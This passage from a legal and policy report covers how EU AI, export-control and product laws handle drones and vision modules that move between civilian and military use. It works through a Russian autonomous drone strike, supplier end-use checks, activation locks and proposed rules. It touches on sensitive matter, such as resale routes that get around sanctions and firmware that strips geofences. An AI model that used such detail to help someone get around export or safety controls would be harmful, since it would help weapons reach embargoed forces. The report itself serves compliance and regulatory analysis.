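| Molniya drones recovered in the city contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia identified them | Established |
| The drone that killed the three people had one too | Ukrainian investigators say so | Reported by officials |
| Nobody was steering it by radio | Investigators found no antennas; none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting | Strong inference |
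| It could choose its own target | Officials say they read this in the computer's unencrypted code | Reported by officials, who have not published the code |
| It was heading for propane tanks | Officials say its developers had trained it to recognise them | Inference, since it hit a wall first |

The two drones that reporters examined had failed to explode. The Russian exile news site Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article.

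The missing antennas do not prove that the drone selected its own target, because a drone can also fly to programmed coordinates without a radio link. The Jetson does not prove it either, although DroneXL argues that a drone flying to programmed coordinates would have no use for one. The investigators also found images of the terrain on the computer, and matching those to the camera's view takes enough computing power to justify a Jetson by itself. The code is therefore the best evidence that the drone selected its target, but outsiders have to rely on the officials' description of it.

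The finding fits a longer pattern. Three days before the strike, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister described another Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. In April, Bondar had concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the deaths in the strike were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. It is safer to call them the first documented deaths, since Bondar's April study mentions civilian casualties in connection with the V2U.

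Whether the drone chose its own target makes little difference for export control, because a Jetson that only helped it navigate would still have been a foreign computer inside a Russian weapon. Nvidia told The New York Times that it sells the computer, which costs a few hundred dollars, to students, developers and startups. The company said it does not sell the computer in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely. None of the published accounts traces how the one in this drone reached Russia.

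A catch-all works poorly for such a product because it depends on the exporter's knowledge. The manufacturer may sell thousands of computers to a distributor for civilian customers, and each resale makes it harder for the manufacturer to know the final use. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* suggests watching resellers and distributors more closely instead of restricting manufacturers. Bondar's evidence on trade through China and Hong Kong supports that emphasis. But a distributor can't vet everyone who buys a single computer, so closer checks are most practical for large or repeated orders.

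### Why openly published software escapes both systems

An exported computer can be checked when it crosses a border, but anyone can download the code of the autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot from public websites, change it and install it on a drone.

Publishing code online can count as an export, but general notes in Annex I exclude software "in the public domain" from the dual-use list. In export law, software is in the public domain if its publisher has not restricted its further distribution, even if it is under copyright and has an open-source licence. The European Union made a similar exception for technical assistance that only passes on public information. A developer who explains a PX4 setting on an open forum is therefore in a different position from one who privately adapts the autopilot for a customer, because the adapted version and the advice are not public.

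The exception in the notes only takes public software off the dual-use list, so Article 4, which covers unlisted items, can still apply. In principle, a publisher who knew that a weapons maker in an embargoed country was waiting for a particular release might have to notify the authority. In practice, publishers rarely know enough, because there is no contract, named buyer or destination. The dual-use notes also do not govern software on the military list, so publishing a terminal guidance program for attack drones may not free it from control.

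Article 2(12) of the AI Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. In PX4, this exemption would matter mainly for the experimental neural network module. It does not protect a manufacturer that builds an open-source tracker into a drone and lets the tracker steer. If the tracker is then a high-risk safety component, the manufacturer is responsible for it as if it had written the code.

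ArduPilot and PX4 treat weapons differently. ArduPilot's code of conduct commits its developers not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use it. This policy can determine who gets the developers' help, but it does not restrict who can use the code, because ArduPilot's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run the software for any purpose. ZIR System, the Ukrainian maker of target-detection modules, can therefore use ArduPilot whether or not the developers approve. PX4's BSD licence does not restrict military use either, and it lets companies keep their changes secret. Lorenz Meier, who created PX4, now runs Auterion, which sells guidance kits for attack drones.

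Open-weight AI models raise the same problem. According to Bondar, Russian developers adapt these models for government and military use instead of building large models from scratch. The models they adapt include Llama and Mistral from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

There are good reasons to exempt public code from licensing. A licence requirement would burden universities and inspection companies, and it could not recall existing copies. But the exemption also means that nobody can refuse a copy to an army. Authorities can still control what a weapons maker has to get from a particular supplier, such as computers, cameras, private modifications, combat footage and engineering support.

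### An end-use check for Case C

The manufacturer in Case C should make these checks before it accepts the order:

1. Confirm that the module is still unlisted. A change made for the buyer can put it on the military list.
2. Identify the buyer, its owners and the final user, and compare them with the EU's sanctions lists. If the module contains American parts, check the Entity List too.
3. Ask for a signed statement of which drones the module is for, who will fly them and where.
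4. Compare the order with what the buyer can plausibly use. A company that builds 200 drones a month does not need 5,000 modules a month.
5. Look up the module's customs code and, if the code requires it, put the ban on re-export to Russia in the contract, with remedies.
6. Check the national rules on suspicion, and ask the authority about any doubt that the buyer cannot resolve.
7. Keep the answers, and repeat the check when the buyer, the quantity or the destination changes.

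Article 4 does not require a signed statement for an unlisted item that needs no licence. A statement is still worth having, because the manufacturer can compare later orders with what the buyer signed and has evidence that it asked.

A seller who sees a warning sign should ask the buyer about it rather than automatically refuse the sale, especially if the buyer is in a country at war. Ukrainian drone makers, for example, have good reason to hide their factories from Russian attacks. The table lists some common signs and ways to resolve them.

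| Warning sign | Possible innocent reason | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer will not give a factory address | Protection from attack | Confirm the company with the Ukrainian authorities |
| The buyer is new and has no known drone | Many wartime firms are new | Ask for a prototype, a military customer or a state contract |
| The order is far larger than known production | A new state contract | Ask for evidence; deliver in stages |
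| Delivery goes to a third country | Assembly abroad | Identify the factory and check that country's rules |
| An unrelated company pays | A donor or charity is funding the order | Identify the payer and its connection to the buyer |
| The buyer does not want help fitting the module | It has its own engineers | Ask which autopilot and airframe it uses |
| The buyer refuses the ban on re-export | None that would justify the sale | Do not sell |

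Several unresolved warning signs together can be grounds for suspicion. In Sweden or Italy, the manufacturer would need a licence if it suspected that the modules were going to a weapons maker in an embargoed country. In Germany, it would not need one on suspicion alone, but it should still ask the authority, since the sanctions also prohibit indirect sales to Russia.

If the buyer is a genuine Ukrainian manufacturer and its answers are consistent, the sale of the unmodified module probably needs no export licence. Even a careful check cannot prevent Russian forces from recovering a module from a drone that fails to explode. It also cannot bind a later owner, although technical locks may limit what that owner can do with the software.

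## What to do when a system changes between civilian and military use

A drone or vision module can change purpose years after it is sold, even if the seller was careful. An army may take over a power company's inspection drones during a war, or a police force may borrow a reconnaissance drone from the army in peacetime. The AI Act does not cover a civilian system's purely military use, but it does cover a military system from its first flight on a civilian or police task.

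### What the original provider still owes

Suppose the power company in Case A hands its quadcopters to the national army, which flies them over enemy positions. Article 2(3) excludes military use "with or without modification", so the manufacturer does not have to show that its tracker is accurate enough for soldiers. The manufacturer keeps its duties for drones of the same model that civilians use. If the army discovers a fault in combat that could also steer an inspection drone into a worker, the manufacturer still has to deal with it for its civilian customers.

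Article 25 determines when someone else takes over as provider. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

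The AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so they cannot be high-risk under it. Converting a civilian system for purely military use therefore does not make a company a provider under Article 25. If a company retrains a civilian drone's tracker on armoured vehicles for an army, for example, the Act makes nobody responsible for the resulting weapon.

Responsibility follows from the law of armed conflict, which binds states, commanders and operators. CMS points out that after a wrongful outcome, an investigation has to cover the whole chain, from design and testing to procurement, supervision and use. The original manufacturer may therefore have to explain how its software works, even if it had no duty to make the software fit for combat.

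The chain is hardest to trace when several companies keep changing their software. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set its alarms. An update improves the first system but changes the distribution of its scores, so the second may perform worse even though nobody changed it. The same could happen in Case C if the manufacturer improved its insulator tracker and the buyer's steering software relied on the old output. The contract should specify who tests the two together after each update.

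### Is battlefield use "reasonably foreseeable misuse"?

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks of such misuse. For an inspection drone's navigation or steering, this duty will take effect only through the future aviation rules.

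There is a good argument that the definition covers battlefield use. Both sides in Ukraine have flown commercial drones in combat for years, so a manufacturer should expect that someone might arm its drones. The definition does not require the misuse to be accidental. The European Commission says that providers must consider foreseeable misuse before they place a system on the market, and manufacturers can take precautions, such as making it hard to remove the minimum distance between the drone and a tracked object.

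The military exclusion is an argument against requiring providers to design their products to prevent military use, because such a requirement would indirectly restrict use that the Act excludes. Under Recital 24, armed forces should remain able to use systems that fall within the Act. Article 9(3) also limits the provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A buyer who replaces the steering software and adds a warhead has removed most of what the provider could control.

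The argument against including attacks in the risk assessment is stronger when an army carries them out. It does not cover a private person who attaches explosives to a drone and flies it into a crowd in an EU city, because that person has no military, defence or national security purpose. The Commission also says the exemption for personal use should not cover criminal activities. A provider of a high-risk steering function should therefore include deliberate attacks by private individuals in its risk assessment. Measures against such attacks may also slow down an army's engineers, but the Act does not require them to.

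### Which rules take over

Three sets of military rules could apply once a civilian component becomes part of a weapon. They differ in how closely the component itself must be examined.

| Rules | Who has to act | What they examine | Do they cover a commercial vision module alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | States that are party to the treaty | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Usually only as part of the weapon |
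| US Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | No |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | NATO and its member states | AI applications they develop or consider deploying | Possibly, if the module contains AI |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, so a module supplier does not have to carry out its own review. All EU member states, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

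Once an army fits a commercial camera drone with a grenade release, the combination is a new weapon and the army should review it. A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) extends reviews to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Reviewers need to know how often a tracking module loses its target or locks on to the wrong one, but the supplier may have measured this only on insulators. An army that buys commercial modules should therefore ask for test data in the purchase contract and run its own tests on military targets. CMS says that procurement law also affects audit rights and control over updates.

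The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new approval.

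A drone with the terminal guidance common in Ukraine would probably count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because a pilot selects the target. It would need testing but no senior approval. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a vision module in a reconnaissance drone until someone builds the module into a weapon.

NATO's first AI strategy, published in 2021 and revised in 2024, set out six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability means that an AI application has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. The principles refer to AI applications rather than weapons, so they can also cover a tracker in an unarmed drone. But they are political commitments by governments, and a supplier has to follow them only if a contract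 or national law requires it.

None of the three rules requires anyone to assess a commercial module before a military buyer appears. That is reasonable for a camera or a navigation program, whose danger depends on the system it is built into. But the weapon's reviewers may treat the module as a finished product and rely on civilian test results that are weak evidence of how it will perform in combat.

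### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules specifically for lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

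The negotiating countries did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any state can block a treaty, and some observers want to move the negotiations elsewhere.

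The negotiators can build on a set of possible elements that an expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported the adoption to delegates at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said at the meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

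An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A vision module on its own does not fit this description, and neither does a drone whose pilot picks the target. The drone in the Swedish test probably would fit, because the draft still counts a system as autonomous if a person only sets the parameters of the target.

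The draft also said that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. New detector weights could have that effect without any change to the drone's hardware. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted this part of the text to become the basis for legal rules and pointed out that Article 36 already requires weapon reviews.

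The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies two gaps in the July 2026 draft. The draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. A weapon whose detector correctly recognises buses could still destroy this one after it has regained its protection.

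The November decision creates no duties for a company that sells drone software. A supplier whose customers build weapons that select their own targets should still follow the talks, because governments may write the agreed elements into procurement contracts before any treaty exists.

### From military to civilian: who has to make the system comply

A military system used for another purpose, even temporarily, falls within the AI Act, according to the wording of Recital 24 on Mishcon de Reya's site. Whoever uses it for that purpose should ensure that it complies, unless it already does. The European Commission adds that the user has to verify this before the new use begins. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but the result follows from Article 2(3).

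How much work a change of use involves depends on the new use. If an army lends a drone to a fire service to map smoke, the fire service has few duties under the AI Act. If border guards use the same drone to detect people crossing a frontier, the system becomes high-risk and someone has to take on the provider's duties.

Under Article 25, whoever changes the intended purpose normally becomes the provider. CERRE explains that a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. This rule is harder to apply to a purely military system, which never had a conformity assessment to compare the change with. CERRE raises the same difficulty for general-purpose AI systems. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

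A new provider needs help from the initial one. Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has specified that the initial provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. But the initial provider is exempt from this duty if it "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

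It is doubtful whether the duty binds a company that sold its system only to an army, because the Act did not apply to that sale. The company arguably comes under Article 25(2) when the system enters the Act's scope. But that argument has limited practical value, since the company could have put the opt-out in its manual, and the Act also protects trade secrets. The new user should get the right to documents by contract.

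### Case D: the army lends its drone to the police

In this example, the army's version of the quadcopter has its own manual and a tracker retrained on armoured vehicles, and its sale qualified for the exclusion. The police force can work through these steps.

1. **Establish the purpose.** Following a burglary suspect's car is law enforcement, so the AI Act applies.
2. **Identify the deployer.** If the police decide when and how to fly, they are the deployer. If the army flies at their request but keeps responsibility for the flight, the army is probably the deployer, and the purpose is still law enforcement.
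3. **Check the bans.** The Act tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. The Commission says that bans apply to a deployer whatever the provider wrote in its terms of use.
4. **Check whether the use is high-risk.** Following a chosen car is not high-risk under Annex III, but recognising people at a distance by their faces is.
5. **Identify the provider.** If the use is high-risk, the police force has probably changed the intended purpose and become the provider. If the army altered the system for police work before lending it, the army is the better candidate.
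6. **Check the loan itself.** The army's purchase contract or an export licence may forbid passing the drone on. A loan to another country's police would probably need a transfer licence.

Case D is fairly straightforward if the police only follow cars. The tracker is an AI system subject to light general duties, national law governs the flight, and data protection law governs the footage. The police should still test the tracker, since a network retrained on armoured vehicles may easily confuse two similar cars.

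Case D becomes difficult if the drone identifies people by their faces or detects them at a border. Once the high-risk duties for these areas start to apply in December 2027, the police force would have to prove that the system meets requirements its designers did not consider.

| Requirement | What the police force needs | Why it may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The origin of the images, and evidence that they suit the new task | The army may have classified the footage |
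| Accuracy | Test results for people in towns | The manufacturer tested on vehicles in open country |
| Technical documentation | A description of the design and its limits | The purchase contract may give it only to the army |
| Record-keeping | Automatic logs of what the system did | The army may have ordered a version without logs, so that a captured drone reveals little |
| Correction of faults | Source code or the manufacturer's support | The manufacturer may not have given the code even to the army |

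Article 46 of the Act allows police facing a specific and imminent threat to life to put a high-risk system into service before its conformity assessment and request authorisation during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. But the authority can grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the high-risk requirements, so a police force without test records may be unable to obtain it.

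A police force has better options than reconstructing the missing evidence. It can borrow the commercial inspection version, whose provider must already comply with the Act, although the force would still have to check any new high-risk use. It can fly the military drone by hand with the AI functions switched off. For regular use, it can ask the manufacturer to sell a police version and be the provider of that version. An army that expects to lend out its drones should write the right to share documents and test records into the purchase contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

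### What the experts warn about

Several experts Besliu interviewed see this lack of evidence as a structural weakness of the AI Act. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says checking a system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because by then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that systems trained on classified or biased military data may fail civilian standards.

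Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military AI develops without controls, arguing that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory". This partly answers the concern, since an army that tested its drone thoroughly should have useful records. But military tests measure whether a system finds enemy equipment, and they may not cover the errors that would lead police to stop the wrong person.

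No EU institution has the authority to track AI systems from projects funded by the European Defence Fund after those projects end. A national authority may therefore learn of a transfer between the army and a police force only if one of them reports it.

These warnings rest mainly on legal reasoning and experience with surveillance technology. Slijper's main example is facial recognition from companies such as Clearview AI, which also sell outside the military. It shows how easily a technology spreads between markets, but it is not a case of a military system excluded from AI regulation entering police service. The interviews do not document such a transfer of a drone.

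The ICRC warns of a more serious version of Case D, in which autonomous weapons designed to target people could spread to law enforcement. Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a drone that selects and attacks a person could hardly meet that standard. An army that lends drones to the police should therefore remove the attack functions from the software as well as the weapons from the airframe.

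### What a maker can do after the sale

A manufacturer can influence what happens to its product later in several ways, but most of them work better on a customer who wants to keep dealing with the manufacturer than on an enemy.

Contract terms are the cheapest way to control a change of use. A manufacturer can prohibit military use, resale or removal of safety limits, and it can make support depend on compliance. For a military product, the manufacturer can use the opt-out in Article 25(2) by stating clearly in the manual that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A general ban on civilian use would be less certain to trigger the opt-out. Contracts do not physically prevent misuse, and they do not bind a soldier who captures a drone.

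Leaving a market has also had limited effect. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and said it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. Direct sales ended, but buyers in both countries kept getting the drones through resellers elsewhere, and Ukrainian units were still flying DJI Mavics almost four years later.

Geofencing, in which software stops a drone from flying in certain areas, goes further because it limits drones that customers already own. DJI used it over parts of Iraq and Syria in 2017, when the Islamic State group was arming small drones. In March 2022 Ukraine asked the company to block drones that Russian forces were using. DJI replied that it could block its drones across the whole country, but that this would affect every user there and that some would find ways around it. Ukrainian units depended on the same drones, so a general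 block would have hurt them too. Russian programmers later distributed 1001, replacement firmware that removes DJI's flight limits from its drones.

A geofence also depends on an accurate position for the drone. Visual navigation often measures only movement from the starting point, so without satellite signals a module may not detect a forbidden area unless someone has entered the starting position correctly. A geofence makes little sense for the module in Case C, because the buyer needs the drone to work wherever the front line moves.

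An activation lock suits Case C better. The manufacturer can make each module start only with a key tied to its buyer and aircraft. The buyer can enter the key at the factory, so the drone needs no connection in flight, and a stolen or resold module would not run. A similar measure worked in 2022, after Russian troops took tractors and combines from a dealer in occupied Melitopol. The machines ended up in Chechnya, but the dealer had disabled them remotely. Thieves could still have sold them for parts. Similarly, a captured vision module still contains a usable camera and a general-purpose computer that can run other software if an engineer installs it.

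A manufacturer that discovers a breach can stop sending new tracker weights and security fixes, but this works slowly because the software already on the drone keeps running. Losing updates matters most where conditions change quickly, such as when an enemy adopts new jamming or camouflage. A customer at war may refuse to depend on a foreign company's permission and therefore ask for the source code. Handing it over would weaken the manufacturer's control and could require an export licence.

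The manufacturer in Case C could combine a ban on resale with factory activation and signed updates, which the module accepts only if they come from the manufacturer. It should avoid a remote off switch, because an enemy who gained control of it could ground the buyer's whole fleet. There are no published figures on how often such locks have stopped diversion of drone software, so a manufacturer should use them in addition to checking the buyer before the sale.

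## Choosing where the law should draw the military boundary

A manufacturer's contracts and activation locks work within a military boundary set by legislators, and that boundary differs from one law to the next. A new rule can use any of four tests to draw it: the system's purpose, the user's identity, the product's design, or its technical performance. The choice affects who has to comply, how early a company can know which side of the boundary its product falls on, and how easily it can get the product onto the side it prefers.

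### How four laws word the exclusion

Under the AI Act's purpose test, a system is outside the law only if its purposes are exclusively military, defence or national security. Other laws use looser or quite different wording.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" without any such condition. The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty.

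"Related to" is much wider than "exclusively", because a drone that mainly counts lorries at a border could also collect information useful to an intelligence service. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises the security clause as a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to any type of entity, so it can cover a private contractor. But the clause only removes an obligation, so a state may still apply the convention to its intelligence services.

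South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, excludes AI that is solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree. English summaries differ on whether the AI must be both developed and used solely for those purposes. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, writes "developed or used", while Chambers' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used". If the rule means "or", a commercial inspection drone that an army flies only for reconnaissance could be excluded, but if it means "and", the drone could not be, because its engineers developed it for inspection. A drafter should choose deliberately between "and" and "or".

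The Korean decree also lets the government decide which systems qualify, so a company cannot exclude its product merely by describing it as military. A government can change a decree faster than a statute. APC (2025) reports that Korean civil society groups are concerned about the exemption, and it describes police plans to fly drones on regular patrols and to document demonstrations. If a future decree stretched "security" to cover such flights, the people under them would lose the Act's protection without a vote in parliament.

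The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" (European Union, 2024), so the exclusion depends on a product's history. An ordinary inspection drone therefore remains covered when an army buys it. The army's own version of the quadcopter in Case D would probably remain outside the Cyber Resilience Act when the police borrow it, although the AI Act would apply from the first police flight.

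EU machinery law excludes products "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", according to the text on EUR-Lex. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which the current regulation replaces, contains the same phrase. The machinery regulation is the only one of the four laws that mentions the police. The exclusion matters little for flight, since machinery law covers only a drone's other risks, but its wording shows that legislators can choose whether to exclude police products along with military ones.

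The table compares the four laws on two purchases. It assumes that the law would otherwise apply to the drone.

| Law | An army buys an unmodified inspection drone for reconnaissance | A police force buys a drone built for police work |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded, as a defence matter | Covered, unless the work relates to national security |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Depends on the decree and on whether civilian development counts | Probably covered, unless the decree designates it |
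| Cyber Resilience Act | Covered | Covered, unless built exclusively for national security |
| EU machinery law | Covered | Excluded |

### Running the four cases through the four tests

None of these laws uses technical performance to draw the military boundary, though export control lists do. The user's identity is only a secondary factor. The Council of Europe convention requires states to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but lets each state choose how to address the risks from other private actors.

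The next table shows whether each system would count as military if a law relied on one test alone. In this example, the performance test treats any tracker as military if it can follow a moving vehicle at 500 metres.

| Case | Purpose | User | Design | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection drone for a power company | No | No | No | Yes, if the tracker reaches 500 metres |
| B: the same drone for a defence ministry | Yes for reconnaissance, no for flood rescue | Yes for both | No | Same as Case A |
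| C: vision module for a Ukrainian drone maker | Yes, if the buyer's plans count | No, until the army receives the drone | No if unmodified; yes if retrained on armoured vehicles | Same as Case A |
| D: army drone lent to the police | Yes with the army, no on police work | Yes whenever the army flies it, even for the police | Yes throughout | The loan changes nothing |

The purpose test is designed so that its result changes when a drone's purpose changes, which makes it unstable. In Case D, the result changes on the day of the loan, and the police discover that same day that nobody tested the tracker on people in towns. A provider can also try to manipulate the result through its brochure and manual, though an authority can check these against the contracts and the training data. Despite these faults, purpose is the only test that separates reconnaissance from flood rescue in Case B, and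 the people near the drone need different protection in each.

A user test is simple to check, but the user is often known too late. The engineers who choose the training images may not know who will buy the product, and in Case C a private company stands between the manufacturer and the army. Armies could also exploit the test by lending their name to a civilian project, and weapons buyers could avoid a military label by ordering through a contractor.

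Classifying a drone by its design gives the most stable result and settles its status before the sale, but it doesn't account for later events. In Case D, the drone would still count as military while following a burglary suspect, so civilian AI law would not protect the suspect or anyone else on the street. A company can also hide a military product's design by splitting the product into several deliveries.

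Performance is the least suitable test for civilian AI law because the tracker performs equally well for the power company and the ministry. Where software sets the limit, a manufacturer could also easily evade the test by shipping a tracker capped at 400 metres and sending the buyer an unlocking key afterwards.

A law that protects people from unsafe AI should therefore keep purpose as its main test and treat design as evidence of purpose. The reasons for this do not apply to export control.

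### Why AI law and export control can disagree

The AI Act protects people inside the EU market, such as a worker on a pylon, from badly made or badly used AI. Export control limits who can obtain a capability, however well made, because it could help an enemy's drone find its target. These risks are separate, so a system can pose both, only one, or neither.

| | On no control list | On a control list |
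|---|---|---|
| AI Act applies | Inspection tracker sold to a power company | The same tracker in a drone that flies for 65 minutes |
| AI Act does not apply | Unmodified vision module shipped to Ukraine | Tracker retrained on armoured vehicles and sold only to an army |

Mistakes are also harder to reverse under export law than under AI regulation. An authority that discovers a civilian tracker is unsafe can order a correction and stop further sales, but nobody can recall a military tracker once a licensing official has let it reach an embargoed army. Export officials therefore need tests they can apply before anyone uses the product, which favours tests based on design and performance.

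A drafter should decide separately what the AI Act excludes and what export law controls. If the AI Act excluded every product on the dual-use list, its safety rules would not cover a fire service's drone that was listed only for its long endurance. Exempting products that comply with the AI Act from export law could let a manufacturer sell a tracker to a hostile army because it was well documented.

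### How broad should the exclusion be?

Governments that defend a broad exclusion start from the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. A market surveillance authority that could order changes to a reconnaissance drone would influence how a country defends itself. Speed also matters, because both armies in Ukraine keep changing their jamming and countermeasures. A supplier that needed a new conformity assessment for every urgent update might deliver it too late.

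Some governments added an economic argument. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a report for the European land forces organisation Finabel, recounts that member states objected late in the negotiations on the AI Act because they feared the restrictions would make European companies less competitive on the world market. The objections led to significant changes in the text on military AI. This argument is weak for sales like Case C, because the Act does not cover a module shipped out of the Union, but it is stronger for companies that compete to supply European armies.

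The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's paper on the draft Act, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, makes the most detailed case for a narrow exclusion. Seven other groups, including EDRi and Access Now, endorsed the paper. The Commission's draft excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a compromise text from the Council of the EU added an exclusion for national security. In response to the sovereignty argument, the paper says that the Act does not regulate security policy. It says the Act sets basic product requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and security, and that armies have no obvious interest in using inaccurate software.

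This reply is more convincing for purchases than for operations. If the law requires a detector to be accurate, a general can still decide where to fly it. But the Act also bans some practices and lets authorities withdraw systems, and either could interfere with a military operation.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also argues that nobody can identify a national security product in advance, because a developer will not distinguish between software for investigating a drug gang and software for investigating a bomb threat. The Center's main example is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally sold for national security and that clients allegedly also used for law enforcement, with human rights violations in many countries. The final Act answers part of this criticism, since it covers police use whatever the developer intended. But an outside authority may never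 learn that a security service has begun using a tool for ordinary policing.

The paper's replacement text would create new problems by limiting the military exclusion to operations "carried out by military capabilities" under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Read literally, it would subject a Polish army drone patrolling near a Polish barracks to civilian AI rules, because the drone is taking part in national defence rather than an EU operation. For national security, the group wants governments to show that each exemption is strictly necessary and proportionate. A government can show this for a planned use, but a manufacturer can't do so at the time of sale because it doesn't yet know the threat.

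A broad exclusion is easier to defend if something replaces the missing rules. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a mild version of this approach. In a recital, the legislators encouraged member states to give excluded defence products at least the same protection as civilian ones, but this creates no legal duty.

Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers have reason to fear having to meet two sets of requirements. The AI Act adds less to this burden than they may expect, because a power company and an army can use the same compliant system. The harder cases arise when civilian rules conflict with what a military customer wants, for example when the rules require automatic logs and the customer wants a drone without them.

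Security reporting creates a similar conflict. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give a first warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, even for products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Most of the law's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Suppose Russian forces exploit a flaw in a vision module that the manufacturer sells to both inspection firms and Ukrainian drone makers. The law still covers the module because of its civilian sales, so the manufacturer may have to report a flaw that its military customers want to keep secret until they have updated their drones. Legislators could ease this conflict by restricting who sees such reports. Exempting the module altogether would leave the inspection firms unaware of the flaw.

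Other critics accept that civilian rules fit armies badly, and want rules written for military AI. In a policy brief, Kulueva argues that a revised AI Act should cover military AI. One reason is that EU states with different models and data could interpret the same attack differently and respond in conflicting ways. Another is that officers may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) also lists the military exclusion among the Act's gaps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead regulate weapons by what machine learning does in them.

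Torregrosa Basco proposes an EU framework for military and dual-use AI with risk categories like those of the AI Act, including a possible ban on some autonomous weapons. Torregrosa Basco concedes that a comprehensive law would probably need a treaty change, because member states retain power over defence, but suggests that the EU could meanwhile use its powers over research, trade and the internal market to regulate how companies develop and sell such systems.

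Rules on development and sale would have limited reach. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms. A government that opposed the rules could invoke this article for an attack drone, though less easily for a navigation module with civilian buyers. The rules would also not govern how an army uses the finished weapon.

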